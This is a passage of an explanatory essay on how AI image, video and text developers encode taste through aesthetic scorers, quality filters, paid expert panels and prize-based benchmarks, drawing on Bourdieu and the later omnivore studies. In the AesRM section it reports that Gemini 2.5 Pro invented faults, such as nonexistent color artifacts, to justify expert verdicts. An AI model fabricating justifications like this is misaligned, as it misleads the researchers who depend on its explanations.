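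Taylor and colleagues describe this as an "imperial gaze", which judges art by white, western taste. But Greek and Roman art, which western museums have revered for centuries, also has no images that reached 6.5, and it has the lowest median of all. European sculpture and decorative arts has almost the same median as the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and only one of its 37,709 images reached 6.5. At that rate, we would expect 0.16 such images in a department with 6,191, so we can infer very little from a zero. The share of Islamic art that scored 6 or more was over three times that of European sculpture and decorative arts.

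Most of these departments hold mainly objects such as pots, statues and jewelry, and a photograph of a pot against a plain background differs from a painting in ways unrelated to culture. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor's higher scores for flat, figurative pictures may explain part of the pattern, but they seem to explain most of it.

The Asian Art department is better evidence of a cultural bias. It includes Chinese and Indian paintings, many of them flat pictures of mountains or people, yet all of the museum's top-scoring works were by western or Japanese artists. Even the Japanese success was narrow, since two printmakers known for landscapes, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177 top-scoring images. To find out whether culture matters apart from subject and medium, someone would have to compare, say, Chinese, Persian and Dutch landscapes photographed in the same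 way.

Aesthetic scores don't always separate western from non-western countries either. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) reports automatic aesthetic scores for AI-generated images of different countries, though perhaps from a different scorer. Images of Kenya and the US scored highest, and images of Nigeria scored lowest. As AI models repeatedly edited the images, the scores often stayed between 3.0 and 3.5 even when human ratings fell to 1.0, so they failed to reflect much of the loss of cultural authenticity that people noticed.

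For a closer look at painting, Taylor and colleagues scored 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia. This set is mostly western art from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s, so it says more about style than about culture:

| Style or artist | Images | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 646 |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 634 |
| Romanticism | 7,019 | 5.87 | 371 |
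| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 12 |
| Pop Art | 1,483 | 5.05 | 2 |
| Abstract Expressionism | 2,782 | 4.96 | 0 |
| Édouard Cortès | 214 | 7.09 | 208 |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 6.94 | 168 |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 5.51 | 1 |
| Andy Warhol | 107 | 5.22 | 0 |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 5.17 | 0 |

Cortès and Blanchard painted Paris streets, often wet and lamplit, and almost all their work reached the top set. Their paintings also skew the results by subject. Cityscapes had the highest median of any subject, and 539 of 4,602 reached 6.5. If all of the two painters' works count as cityscapes, they account for 70% of those top scores. Without them, about 3.9% of cityscapes would reach 6.5, close to the 3.8% for landscapes.

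Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor is best described as a measure of photorealism, but a better description might be that it gives high scores to conventional, easily recognized pictures of places and people. Photorealism doesn't quite fit their own figures. Impressionist paintings, with their loose brushwork, scored as well as realist ones, while Dalí, who painted melting clocks with great precision, scored below Picasso. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) also found that the predictor gave disproportionately high scores to anime, though it used a small set of images chosen to expose such faults and introduces a competing scorer.

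### What a lower cutoff removes

The cutoff of 6.5 is extreme. Stable Diffusion's developers used 5, which reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. A cutoff of 5 would discard more than half of the images from each of 15 of the museum's 19 departments, including the American Wing. Only European Paintings, Photographs, Drawings and Prints, and the Robert Lehman Collection had median scores above 5. The same cutoff would discard more than half of the Abstract Expressionist paintings in WikiArt but less than half of the realist ones.

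Developers use such a filter because much of the web is junk. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes inspecting samples from 39 million LAION images at different score levels. Low-scoring images were unattractive, with too much text and too little color, while high-scoring images looked artistic or professional. The filter therefore works for somebody who wants to remove advertisements and screenshots, but it would probably also remove a photocopied gig flyer.

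Some developers still use Schuhmann's predictor. *BlendFusion* (2026), a system for producing synthetic training images, offers it as an optional filter to remove badly lit or glitchy pictures. *MONET* (2026), a large open dataset, discards images from its two biggest web sources if they have an aesthetic score below 5.0. Others have moved to different scorers:

- *Fine-T2I* applies a separate model, Aesthetic Predictor V2.5, to its AI-generated images as well as its photographs, with a cutoff of 5.5 for the generated ones.
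- The developers of *WeLM-Image* (2026) trained an internal scorer using comparisons between pairs of images.
- *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes having a general vision-language model rate composition, color and artistic expression, and then keeping the top 70% of the images that passed checks on lettering and on fidelity to the prompt.

Taylor and colleagues' figures don't apply to these scorers, which may have other biases and would each need a separate audit.

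### Good writing, according to GPT-3's filter

OpenAI's researchers built GPT-3's text filter without using ratings. They chose sources they considered good and trained a classifier to find similar text. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*. Their examples of good writing came from Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. They compared these with a random sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Their classifier used short word sequences to tell the two groups apart and was right about 92% of the time. The probability it gives that a new text is "high quality" is the probability that the text came from the chosen sources.

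To find out whose writing passes the filter, the researchers collected 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, which gave them similar texts from different communities. They matched the schools with census data and ran a regression on 968 of them to separate the effects of several factors.

Articles scored higher when they came from larger schools and from more urban, better-educated places with more expensive homes. Each effect was modest. A school's average score rose by one percentage point with a 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with a college degree, or with a doubling of home values. But the effects add up. The regression predicts that a school in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 13 percentage points higher than one in a fully rural county where 15% do and homes cost an eighth as much.

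Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones with the other factors held constant, so the pattern isn't simply one of privilege. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The sample wasn't random, because all the newspapers came from schools that used the same website template.

Subject matter had much larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and sports pieces scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, while doubling an article's length raised it by 9. Gururangan and colleagues didn't control for topic when they compared communities, so part of the gap between schools may arise because students in some places write more about national politics and less about events like the school dance.

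They also compared the filter with other ideas of good writing:

- Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets showed no significant difference in score.
- Among 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the examiners' grades had only a weak correlation with the filter's scores (0.12). The question mattered far more. Essays about advertising scored roughly 69 percentage points higher than essays about whether to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience.
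- Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than nonfiction, novels and even fan fiction.

Selecting for newspaper prose makes little sense as a general measure of quality, though a newspaper editor might reasonably want it, because such a filter can't identify a good poem or a false news story. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that any choice of example texts expresses a language ideology, a set of often unspoken beliefs about which language is proper, and that no collection of text is truly general-purpose.

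### Text filters since GPT-3

The filter that Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt is no longer used, but some later filters still learn from admired sources such as Wikipedia. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) reports that most recent work instead counts text as good if models trained on it do well on standard tests. A smaller group of filters looks for qualities in the text itself, such as educational value.

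These definitions also favor some people's language. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters on texts in African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and on texts in the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Most filters were more likely to keep the mainstream texts, especially among song lyrics and social media posts.

They also estimated how much African American Language remains in 12 public training collections. It made up about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb, a huge collection of web text, but only 0.0009%, or about a thirtieth as much, in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages. These estimates depend on an unreliable detector. When speakers of African American Language checked samples from another collection, they found features of the language in fewer than half of the texts the detector had flagged. Many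 of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names. Some of what strict filters remove under this label is therefore probably spam, and the true drop could be less than thirtyfold.

Developers also use filters to remove offensive text, and these can exclude people whom a quality filter would have let through. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied sentences that at least one of four such filters had flagged. A blocklist of sexual terms had flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs showed the opposite pattern, flagging 3.5% and 5.7%. Two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they checked, including one about a Black woman singing about sex in the early 1970s. That share doesn't describe the web in general, because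 the researchers chose many of the sentences because the automatic systems disagreed on them.

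## Who chooses the examples now?

The ratings behind the LAION predictor came from contest voters and AI enthusiasts. In 2025 and 2026, companies that advertise their models' taste have tended to credit professionals instead, and several startups now sell professional judgment to AI developers. But "professional" can mean a staff designer, an art teacher or a prize jury, and companies differ in how much they reveal.

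### Anthropic's experienced practitioner

Anthropic called Claude Opus 4.7 "more tasteful" in April 2026, referring to interfaces, slides and documents. Its spokesperson told Axios that the standard was that of an experienced practitioner. Under that standard, a designer's peers judge the work, and the audience's views count only if those peers consider them.

The definition also doesn't specify a method, because it concerns what a practitioner *would* think. It would apply equally well if Anthropic had hired designers to rate outputs, relied on its own staff, or had a model predict a designer's opinion.

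A big company's style can spread quickly, whoever the practitioners were. According to Fast Company Middle East's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste*, Anthropic's Claude Design tool, launched in April, has a particular look that is already spreading across the web.

### Choosing in house

Krea's engineers distrust aesthetic scores, so they rely more on their own choices. In a middle stage of training, between the broad first stage and the small hand-picked set near the end, they chose whole sources of images. Lee and colleagues describe these sources as known for good stylistic coverage and high quality, but don't name them. Software then grouped similar images, and a vision-language model named each group and flagged doubtful ones. People reviewed only the flagged groups and dropped several.

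The engineers also wanted Krea 2 to recognize people and things that users mention by name. They ranked English Wikipedia articles with PageRank, which favors pages that other well-linked pages link to, and kept the top 90%. Removing subjects that can't be pictured left about 5 million concepts. The engineers then gave priority to images whose captions mentioned the rare ones. This gives priority to many obscure subjects, but only those that English Wikipedia covers, so a regional textile pattern documented only in Tamil would not benefit.

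For the hand-picked set, Krea trains separate versions of the model on different visual domains and then merges them. The final stage of training relies mainly on an aesthetic score built from preference data. Krea's in-house annotators know the model well, which helps them spot recurring flaws, but that's different from experience as a photographer or illustrator. People who look at one model's images all day might also stop noticing the patterns in them. The sections on data and training don't say how many curators or annotators there are, or what their backgrounds are.

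Krea gets some outside taste through a partnership with the architecture firm Henning Larsen, which comments on the quality and accuracy of its architectural images. In return, the firm gets tools fitted to its own work. Krea's co-founder, Diego Rodriguez, told Fast Company Middle East that he wants similar partners in other fields, "the best in film, the best in architecture". If one firm's advice has enough influence, other architects who use Krea may get images of buildings that suit Henning Larsen's taste.

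The design software company Figma also has its own designers pick examples of "great" and "good" work, which its researchers use to train models further. This seems sensible for a company whose customers are designers, although Figma's designers presumably share some habits that its customers don't.

### Six experts and 20,000 pairs of videos

Researchers at Alibaba and five universities have revealed much more about their judges. *AesRM* (Han, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model for AI-generated video that learned from six experts "from professional art academies". The acknowledgments thank six experts by name, presumably the same people, and list their institutions, all in China. Four are art academies, and the other two are a university of technology and a university of finance and economics, which may also teach art.

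Two experts compared each pair of videos, and if they disagreed, a third also compared the pair. About 20,000 pairs required at least 40,000 comparisons, or about 6,700 per expert if they shared the work equally. The final label was the majority's choice, so it didn't record whether the experts had agreed or split two to one.

The experts followed 15 criteria, which the team based on expert opinion and earlier research on judging images. Several concern craft, such as whether feet touch the ground or objects pass through each other. Others reflect taste, such as the criteria that fault heavy saturation for looking "cheap" and frames that feel "empty or monotonous" and lack the expected detail. Overexposure also counts as a fault unless the prompt explicitly asks for a stylized look. Balanced light is therefore the default, and a director who prefers bleached light has to ask for it.

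The experts gave only brief reasons for their choices, so Han and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro expand some of these reasons into explanations covering all 15 criteria. Gemini sometimes invented faults to justify a verdict, in one case describing severe color artifacts in a video that looked normal. The researchers reduced the problem by generating four explanations per pair and combining the most consistent parts, but they acknowledge that explanations written entirely by experts might work better.

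The better of their two reward models picked the experts' preferred video in 69.4% of test pairs, compared with 56.2% for the LAION predictor. Learning the preferences of six experts didn't make the model consistently better at predicting general human preferences. With ties excluded, it scored 68.9% to the LAION predictor's 58.3% on one benchmark, but 59.7% to 65.1% on another.

Han and colleagues then used the reward model to train Wan2.2, a video generator from Alibaba. When experts compared its videos from before and after the training, they saw a noticeable improvement in about 45% of cases, mostly in visual aesthetics and composition. Since the training rewarded expert preferences and experts also did the grading, the result shows that the method can transfer the experts' taste to a model, but not that this taste suits anyone else.

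### Firms that sell expert taste

A developer who doesn't want to find experts can buy their judgments. Surge, a data company that works with leading AI developers, has poets and other published writers compare outputs side by side. Nick Heiner, its head of reinforcement learning environments, told Fast Company Middle East that the company selects the experts, words their instructions and can give some people's choices more weight. It may also have a second group review the first group's work, and demote people whose reviews seem poor.

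Demotion is a reasonable way to catch careless work, but a reviewer could mistake unusual taste for carelessness. Heiner says the result also reflects "the taste of the data production lead" and of the people who manage the experts. The client's staff then decide what to use, so a poet's preference passes through at least two companies.

Contra Labs draws on a network of more than 1.7 million creative professionals, which also supplied the judges for the Human Creativity Benchmark. Its co-founder, Ben Huffman, says that people at the high end of their fields earn around $50 to $250 an hour for this kind of work. At those rates, 40,000 comparisons at two minutes each would cost about $67,000 to $333,000. A large developer can easily afford that, but a university group might not be able to, which could explain why some panels are so small.

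Taste Labs, a San Francisco startup that launched in June 2026, sells preference datasets, written reasoning, rubrics and test environments, starting with design. Most public information about it comes from the company and its backers. In *Kill the Slop*, Catanzaro (2026) explains why her firm, Amplify Partners, co-led an $18.5 million investment in the startup. She writes that "taste is not democratic" and that developers need the people whose judgments best predict quality.

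But finding those people would require a separate measure of quality, and developers want experts because they lack one. Catanzaro concedes that there is no clean solution. Taste Labs starts with people it has vetted for aesthetic judgment, who then nominate others they think have taste.

The network had about 1,000 contractors, according to a September 2026 Business Insider report summarized in *Taste Labs*, a profile on the jobs site Simplify. If people mostly nominate designers whose work they admire, the first members could strongly influence the taste of the other 900 or so. Catanzaro doesn't identify those first members or who vetted them.

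Catanzaro's reason for avoiding general users is that teams at companies including Runway, Figma and Adobe have told her that preference data from the general public made a model match that feedback more closely but perform worse by experts' standards. This is plausible, but it's secondhand, and she has invested in a company that sells the alternative.

Taste Labs' founder, Thais Castello Branco, wants preference data to preserve disagreements about taste. According to AI Engineer's *Thais Castello Branco*, she thinks two designers who disagree about alignment may have found an error, whereas two who disagree about minimalism may just have different, legitimate preferences. Data that preserves these differences would be more useful than a majority vote to a developer who wants to serve several tastes, although a client could still average it into one score.

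benn's *Can AI make an iPhone?* describes a game on the company's website in which visitors pick the designs they like. Whatever they choose, they see a message saying that their taste rocks.

AI Engineer's *Taste Labs*, a profile based on company sources, reports that Taste Labs was already working with leading AI developers when it launched, but doesn't name the developers. Y Combinator's *Traverse* describes another startup that offers AI labs data meant to let their models "acquire taste". The startup collects this data by recording how people behave in controlled settings. Since these firms rarely name their customers, people who use a well-known model can't tell whether a paid panel shaped its style.

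### Prizewinners as a reference set

Prize juries offer expert judgment that a developer doesn't have to commission. *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark by researchers at Tsinghua University and its research institute in Shenzhen, compared the work of six image generators with award-winning designs from two competitions.

The first, 100 Beste Plakate 2025, honors 100 posters from Germany, Austria and Switzerland without ranking them. Sixty-two are Swiss, 30 German and 8 Austrian, though Switzerland has about 9% of the three countries' population. Swiss designers may have entered more posters, or the jury may have liked theirs better. Either way, a developer who used this set as a general standard for posters would be relying mostly on Swiss graphic design.

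The second competition was the ADC Annual Awards 2026, which cover packaging, books, advertising, illustration and other fields. Chen and colleagues started with 333 winning works but dropped 30, about one in eleven, because at least one generator refused the task under its content rules. These exclusions had nothing to do with the quality of the works and left 303 in the set.

GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, used each winning work and public information about it to write a short brief that didn't specify how the image should look. The researchers revised briefs that failed an automatic review. Each generator then made one image per brief. The same OpenAI model scored all the images and the prizewinners one at a time, without information about who made them. It gave each work five marks, each out of ten, and originality counted for 30% of the total.

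| Source | Posters, overall (0–100) | ADC works, overall (0–100) | Posters, originality (0–10) | Posters, visual organization (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prizewinners | 78.3 | 80.3 | 7.72 | 7.01 |
| ArtArk | 79.6 | 80.7 | 7.14 | 8.29 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 75.8 | 79.7 | 6.36 | 8.12 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 75.2 | 77.0 | 6.54 | 7.76 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 75.1 | 79.5 | 6.29 | 8.02 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | 74.7 | 78.1 | 6.15 | 8.21 |
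| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 72.4 | 72.6 | 6.18 | 7.59 |

Only ArtArk scored higher than the prizewinners overall. On the ADC tasks, it beat the winning work 148 times and lost 141 times. Chen and colleagues calculate that its lead would disappear if originality counted for more than about 36% of the ADC score, or 43% of the poster score.

ArtArk also shares its name with ArtArk-AI, the GitHub account that hosts the benchmark's code. In the main text, Chen and colleagues don't say who makes ArtArk or explain the shared name. A connection wouldn't by itself invalidate the scores, because the judge didn't know which generator had made which image. But people who design a test can still favor a model without meaning to, for instance through their choice of tasks or criteria.

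The scores may reflect the judge's taste more than the generators' ability. All six generators beat the winning posters on visual organization, which covers composition, hierarchy and spacing and was the winners' worst category. The more likely explanation seems to be that GPT-6.1 Sol's scoring favors tidier posters than the jury did, rather than that the jury cared little about organization. The model gave 67 points to a winning poster for a swimming parade in Vienna and between 69.5 and 82.5 to the six AI-made ones.

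The comparison also put the prizewinners at a disadvantage. The judge saw only the first image on each award page, which could be a detail or a film still. It also graded the winners against briefs that their designers had never received. The brief for the swimming parade requires the poster to make clear that participants need a ticket, which the original client may not have wanted.

No designers checked the scores either. Chen and colleagues explain that human evaluation is subjective and costly. But in the earlier *PosterIQ* tests, AI models often failed to separate strong posters from weak ones when scoring them one at a time, as the judge does here. *DesignTaste* takes its subjects from the juries, but an AI model decides what counts as good, using criteria adapted from three other design awards. A developer who trained a generator to do well on it would mostly be teaching it to make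 designs that GPT-6.1 Sol scores highly.

### What the developers disclose

The table covers only the accounts discussed above, so a company may have published more elsewhere.

| Case | Who chose | How they were recruited | From where | What the account leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Whether any practitioner rated the outputs |
| Krea 2 | Curators and in-house annotators | From within the company, for the annotators | Krea | Their number and backgrounds |
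| Figma's models | Staff designers | Already employees | Figma | Their number, and what separates "great" from "good" |
| AesRM | Six experts | Not stated | Chinese art academies and universities | Their pay and the reasons for choosing them |
| Surge | Poets and other published writers, among others | Not stated | Not stated | The selection criteria and the clients |
| Contra Labs | Creative professionals | Through Contra's hiring platform | A network of over 1.7 million | Which members do the work, and for which clients |
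| Taste Labs | About 1,000 "Tastemakers" | Vetting, then nomination by members | Not stated | The first members, who vetted them, and the clients |
| DesignTaste, posters | A prize jury, then one AI judge | By the competition | Winners from Switzerland, Germany and Austria | The jurors |
| DesignTaste, ADC works | Prize juries, then one AI judge | By the competition | Not stated | The jurors and the winners' countries |

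The companies whose models reach the most people aren't the most open. Anthropic's statement identifies nobody, while the fullest list of names comes from the acknowledgments of a research paper. Outsiders can study the outputs of Opus 4.7 or Krea 2 and guess at the taste behind them, but they can't compare it with the taste of the people who chose the examples, because they lack the kind of ratings that Taylor and colleagues had for the LAION predictor. *DesignTaste* is easier to examine because Chen and colleagues released their benchmark data, prompts and revision records. Poster designers could rate the same works to show how far GPT-6.1 Sol's taste is from theirs.

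## Where does expert taste come from?

AI companies use the judgments of designers, writers and jurors. The best-known account of how people learn taste comes from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. He argued that families and schools teach taste, that people mistake it for a natural gift, and that it helps well-off families pass on their social position.

### What Bourdieu found in 1960s France

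Bourdieu's *Distinction* (1984, first published in French in 1979) drew on a survey of 1,217 people. His team questioned 692 of them in Paris, Lille and a small provincial town in 1963, and the rest in 1967 and 1968. Twenty-five questions covered tastes in areas including furniture, clothes, food, singers, films, paintings and music, because he suspected that a person's choices in these areas would fit together.

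The survey is better at showing how groups differed than at showing what people in France as a whole liked. Bourdieu included extra middle- and upper-class people so that he could compare small groups within those classes, and he left out farmers and farm workers after a trial showed that the questions didn't suit them. Some groups were still tiny. There were 19 university teachers and 14 artists and other cultural producers.

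In one question, people picked their three favorites from a list of 16 pieces of music. The list included *The Blue Danube*, a popular waltz by Johann Strauss, and *The Well-Tempered Clavier*, Bach's collection of keyboard preludes and fugues.

| Class | Education | People | Chose the Strauss | Chose the Bach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Vocational certificate or less | 143 | 65% | 1% |
| Middle | Vocational certificate or less | 243 | 64% | 1.5% |
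| Middle | Secondary-school certificate | 289 | 31% | 5% |
| Middle | Some higher education | 46 | 3% | 21% |
| Upper | Secondary-school certificate | 107 | 14% | 3% |
| Upper | Some higher education | 325 | 16.5% | 19% |

Education seems to matter more here than class. Working- and middle-class people with little schooling made almost identical choices, and middle-class people with some higher education chose the Bach about as often as upper-class people did. Across the survey, Bourdieu also found that education was the best predictor of taste, followed by the father's occupation.

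Bourdieu also had interviewers name various subjects and ask whether each would make a beautiful photograph. Among people with no more than a primary-school certificate, 15.5% said the bark of a tree would, compared with 60.5% of those with the highest qualifications. For a child's first communion, the figure was 51% among the least qualified, 7% among people with an ordinary university degree, and 25.5% among the most qualified. His explanation is that the most educated people were asserting that anything can be beautiful if one looks at it the right way. So an annotator's schooling could affect which pictures end up in a reference set.

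### How taste could preserve class

Bourdieu explains these patterns with the idea of habitus, the lasting habits of perception and judgment that people acquire from the conditions they live in. He compares it to handwriting, which stays recognizable whether someone uses a pen on paper or chalk on a blackboard. Similarly, a person's habitus can show up in their furniture, meals and favorite songs. He argues that people who have had to worry about money tend to ask what a thing is for, while people with an easier life are free to care more about its form.

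A habitus brings advantages when it matches what powerful institutions value. Suppose a child's parents play the piano and take her to museums. She arrives at school with cultural capital, already at ease with the things her teachers value. The school rewards her with good grades, and her qualifications later help her get a good job. Because she learned much of this early and at home, her ease looks like talent. Bourdieu concludes that legitimate taste (a taste for works that schools and museums recognize) helps to reproduce class differences and makes them seem deserved.

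One of his comparisons separates what people learn at school from what they pick up at home. Among people with at least a university degree, 32.5% of both those from working-class homes and those from upper-class homes could name the composers of at least 12 of the 16 pieces. But when asked which pieces they knew, only 26.5% of those from working-class homes claimed at least 12, compared with 40% of those from upper-class homes. Both groups had apparently learned the same facts at school, but those from upper-class homes had also gained familiarity with the music at home, or at least the confidence to claim it. The survey included at most a few dozen graduates from working-class homes, however, so the gap is uncertain.

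Bourdieu's survey can't establish the claim that taste preserves class position. His team questioned each person once, so the results show that taste and class were correlated, but not that anyone's taste got them a better job.

His third main concept is the field, an area such as painting or graphic design in which people compete for recognition under rules of their own. In a field with a long history, much of a work's meaning depends on how it differs from earlier works. A jury might honor a messy poster because tidy ones have become routine, but someone who sees only the poster wouldn't know that. The training data for a model that learns from prizewinners usually includes the posters without that history.

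### How works come to count as art

Bourdieu uses the word "consecration" for the process by which prizes, museums, schools and critics mark some works as legitimate art. Consecration can change how people see the same thing, such as nudity on stage. Bourdieu quotes one writer who thought naked dancers at the Opera kept an "inviolable purity", and another who objected to the nude scene in the musical *Hair* as a box-office gimmick.

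Institutions also change what they consecrate. Bourdieu gives popular photography and kitsch as examples of things they had not yet consecrated. He also notes that artists had already taken up several of the subjects in his photography question, including the car crash (Andy Warhol) and the first communion (Christian Boltanski).

In *Art Worlds* (1982), the American sociologist Howard Becker focuses on how people cooperate to get work made and shown, rather than on the competition for status that Bourdieu describes. An art world, in Becker's sense, includes everyone whose work is needed to produce its kind of art, such as paint manufacturers, printers, gallery owners and critics as well as artists. They can work together easily because they share conventions, such as how long a concert lasts or how large a painting should be.

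Artists can break these conventions, but they then have more trouble finding people to make, show or review their work. A sculpture that doesn't fit through a gallery's doors may never get an exhibition, however good it is. On Becker's account, a work's reputation therefore depends partly on whether it suited the people and equipment needed to bring it to an audience. Similarly, prize archives and portfolio sites contain only work that somebody finished, photographed and submitted in the expected format.

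### From snobs to omnivores

In the 1990s, American sociologists questioned whether educated people were still snobs. Peterson and Kern (1996), in *Changing Highbrow Taste*, compared national surveys from 1982 and 1992 in which people chose the kinds of music they liked from a list. They counted only 354 of the 11,321 respondents as highbrow, those who liked both classical music and opera and named one of the two as their favorite.

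These highbrows liked an average of 1.74 of five "lowbrow" genres (country, bluegrass, gospel, rock and blues) in 1982 and 2.23 in 1992. The average for everyone else rose less, from 1.80 to 2.07. Younger highbrows liked more of these genres than older ones, but highbrows of all ages also became more open. Peterson and Kern describe this as a shift from snobs to omnivores. The number of complete snobs, who liked no lowbrow or middlebrow music, fell from ten in the first survey to three in the second.

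The definition of highbrow may exaggerate how omnivorous highbrows were compared with everyone else, because people who tick many boxes on a survey are more likely to tick both classical music and opera. This bias wouldn't explain the rise over the decade. But Peterson and Kern warned that two surveys couldn't establish a long-term trend, and *The Instability of Omnivorous Cultural Taste Over Time* (2024), as its title indicates, questions how steady the trend was.

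Omnivores can still use taste to mark status. Peterson and Kern suggest that omnivores appreciate country music by knowing something of its history and great performers, whereas devoted fans see it as part of who they are. In *Democracy versus Distinction*, Johnston and Baumann (2007) found a similar broadening of taste in gourmet food writing, where stale bread, bacon and Rice Krispies had become fashionable.

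Bryson (1996) used a 1993 survey to study which music people disliked. According to Pacific Standard's *What the Music You Hate Says About You*, 1,606 Americans gave their opinions of 18 styles. People with more education rejected fewer genres. But tolerant listeners were most likely to reject gospel, country, rap and heavy metal, the four genres whose fans had the least education. Bryson concluded that broad taste had become a form of cultural capital, which she called multicultural capital.

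The genres people reject have since changed. By 2012, only about a fifth of young Americans rejected rap, a smaller share than rejected country, gospel or opera. Lizardo (2026), in *The Forward March of Categorical Tolerance in the United States*, also reports that the share of Americans who disliked no genre rose from about 5% in 1993 to 16% in 2012 and about 20% in surveys from 2021 to 2025. The most educated people are now overrepresented in this group, though college graduates were slightly underrepresented in 2012. Part of the latest rise may be an artifact, since the recent surveys listed only 12 genres instead of 18, which makes it easier to dislike none.

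Studies outside France and the United States have also found that broad taste has limits. In South Korea, according to Lizardo's review, omnivores still rejected traditional Korean music and trot, an old style of pop, both of which older and less educated people prefer. *Cultural capital today*, by Prieur, Rosenlund and Skjott-Larsen, tested Bourdieu's theory on Danish data, and Lizardo cites it among the research showing that omnivores selectively exclude low-status culture. In Finland, the share of people who disliked no kind of music rose from 14% in 2007 to 20% in 2018, but the researcher suspected that many of them were undecided.

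A curator with omnivorous taste might add a photocopied gig flyer to a reference set for its rough texture, while the band's fans would have chosen a different flyer with a good picture of the singer. A set can therefore cover many genres and still reflect one group's way of looking at them.

### Who becomes an expert

Bourdieu's survey is about 60 years old, but people from well-off homes still hold most arts jobs in the UK. *UK Arts, Culture and Heritage Audiences + Workforce* (McAndrew, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) reports that 60% of arts, culture and heritage workers grew up in a household whose main earner had a managerial or professional job. Ethnic minorities held 10% of jobs in these fields, compared with 15% in the whole economy. *Audiences and Workforce in Arts, Culture and Heritage Sectors* (O'Brien, Taylor and Wang, 2026) found no significant change in workers' class backgrounds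 or ethnic make-up in 2025.

Education is one source of expert taste. In *A Class Act*, Holt-White, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) found that up to 69% of people in core creative occupations, such as artists and writers, have degrees, compared with 26% of all workers. Among graphic designers with degrees, 83% studied a creative subject.

In the same report, the share of successful people who went to private school varies widely with the type of success. It is 8% for pop stars, close to the 7% or so for the UK population, but 35% for actors nominated for BAFTAs, Britain's main film and television awards, and 43% for leading classical musicians. Pop stars owe their position largely to audiences, whereas the other two groups depend more on the approval of institutions. The gap may reflect institutional preferences, but it may also reflect the cost of training, since years of violin lessons are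 expensive and a child who never has them won't reach an audition.

Institutions also differ enormously in how many of their students went to private school. A quarter of the classical musicians had been undergraduates at the Royal Academy of Music, where 60% of students went to private school, compared with 3% at the University for the Creative Arts. A developer who asks for "art school graduates" could therefore get people from very different backgrounds depending on the school.

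Selection continues after people enter the profession, because a panel of experienced practitioners includes only those who stayed. Creative PEC's *Who Stays and Who Leaves?* (2025) cites international research in which women and younger people were especially likely to leave arts occupations.

The people who award prizes can be even less varied. In 2012, the Los Angeles Times found that about 94% of Oscar voters were white and 77% were men. The Academy has since admitted many more women, people of color and members from outside the United States. Experts' nationalities also depend heavily on where a developer recruits them. *AesRM*'s panel apparently came entirely from Chinese institutions, while the Human Creativity Benchmark's was international.

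### What developers get when they recruit experts

A developer who recruits by degree, portfolio or prize chooses from people already selected by schools, employers and juries. A small panel may include nobody from a working-class home. Holt-White and colleagues found that among British creative workers aged 35 or under, about four come from middle-class homes for every one from a working-class home. If a developer picked six people at random from these two groups, the chance of getting nobody from a working-class home would be 0.8⁶, or 26%. Across all occupations, where the ratio is less than two to one, the chance would be under 9%.

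Besides class, these institutions select for skill, persistence, savings and, probably, agreement with their own taste. A degree or prize doesn't show how much each of these contributed to a person's success. An admissions tutor who loves clean layouts may favor applicants with clean portfolios, teach them to make cleaner ones, and later see them join juries. The school's taste can persist this way without anyone intending to exclude people. Taste Labs' system of nominations could extend the same process.

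Recruiting experts from poorer homes might not vary their taste much either. Bourdieu mentions another survey in which art teachers, especially those from working- and middle-class homes, mostly had very "classical" tastes, closer to other teachers' than to artists'. He thought people who learned about culture mainly at school tend to make safer choices than people who grew up with it. If so, a panel of designers from different social classes who all attended the same school could still prefer similar posters.

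It is not known how much any of this has affected a particular AI model. The developers discussed earlier don't report their experts' class backgrounds, and most of the workforce figures come from one country.

### Does training sharpen perception?

Experts may also prefer different things because they notice more. Rushton, a cultural policy scholar, argues in *Reckoning with Pierre Bourdieu and Cultural Policy* that people can use taste to gain status and still make legitimate judgments about art. In his example, someone can come to find Ivan Moravec's recordings of Chopin's Nocturnes beautiful by hearing many piano recordings, reading critics who know more, and listening closely for subtleties in the playing.

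Rushton also doubts that Bourdieu's theory of status could be proved wrong. If elites liked bad music and junk movies, a defender could reply that they were snobbish about those too. The omnivore research strengthens this worry, since sociologists have now interpreted both narrow and broad taste as signs of status.

But Bourdieu agreed that training changes perception. He wrote that a person who hasn't learned the code of an art form "feels lost in a chaos of sounds and rhythms". The disagreement is about whether what experts notice explains what they prefer. Whether a judgment's social origins make it less valid is a separate, philosophical question.

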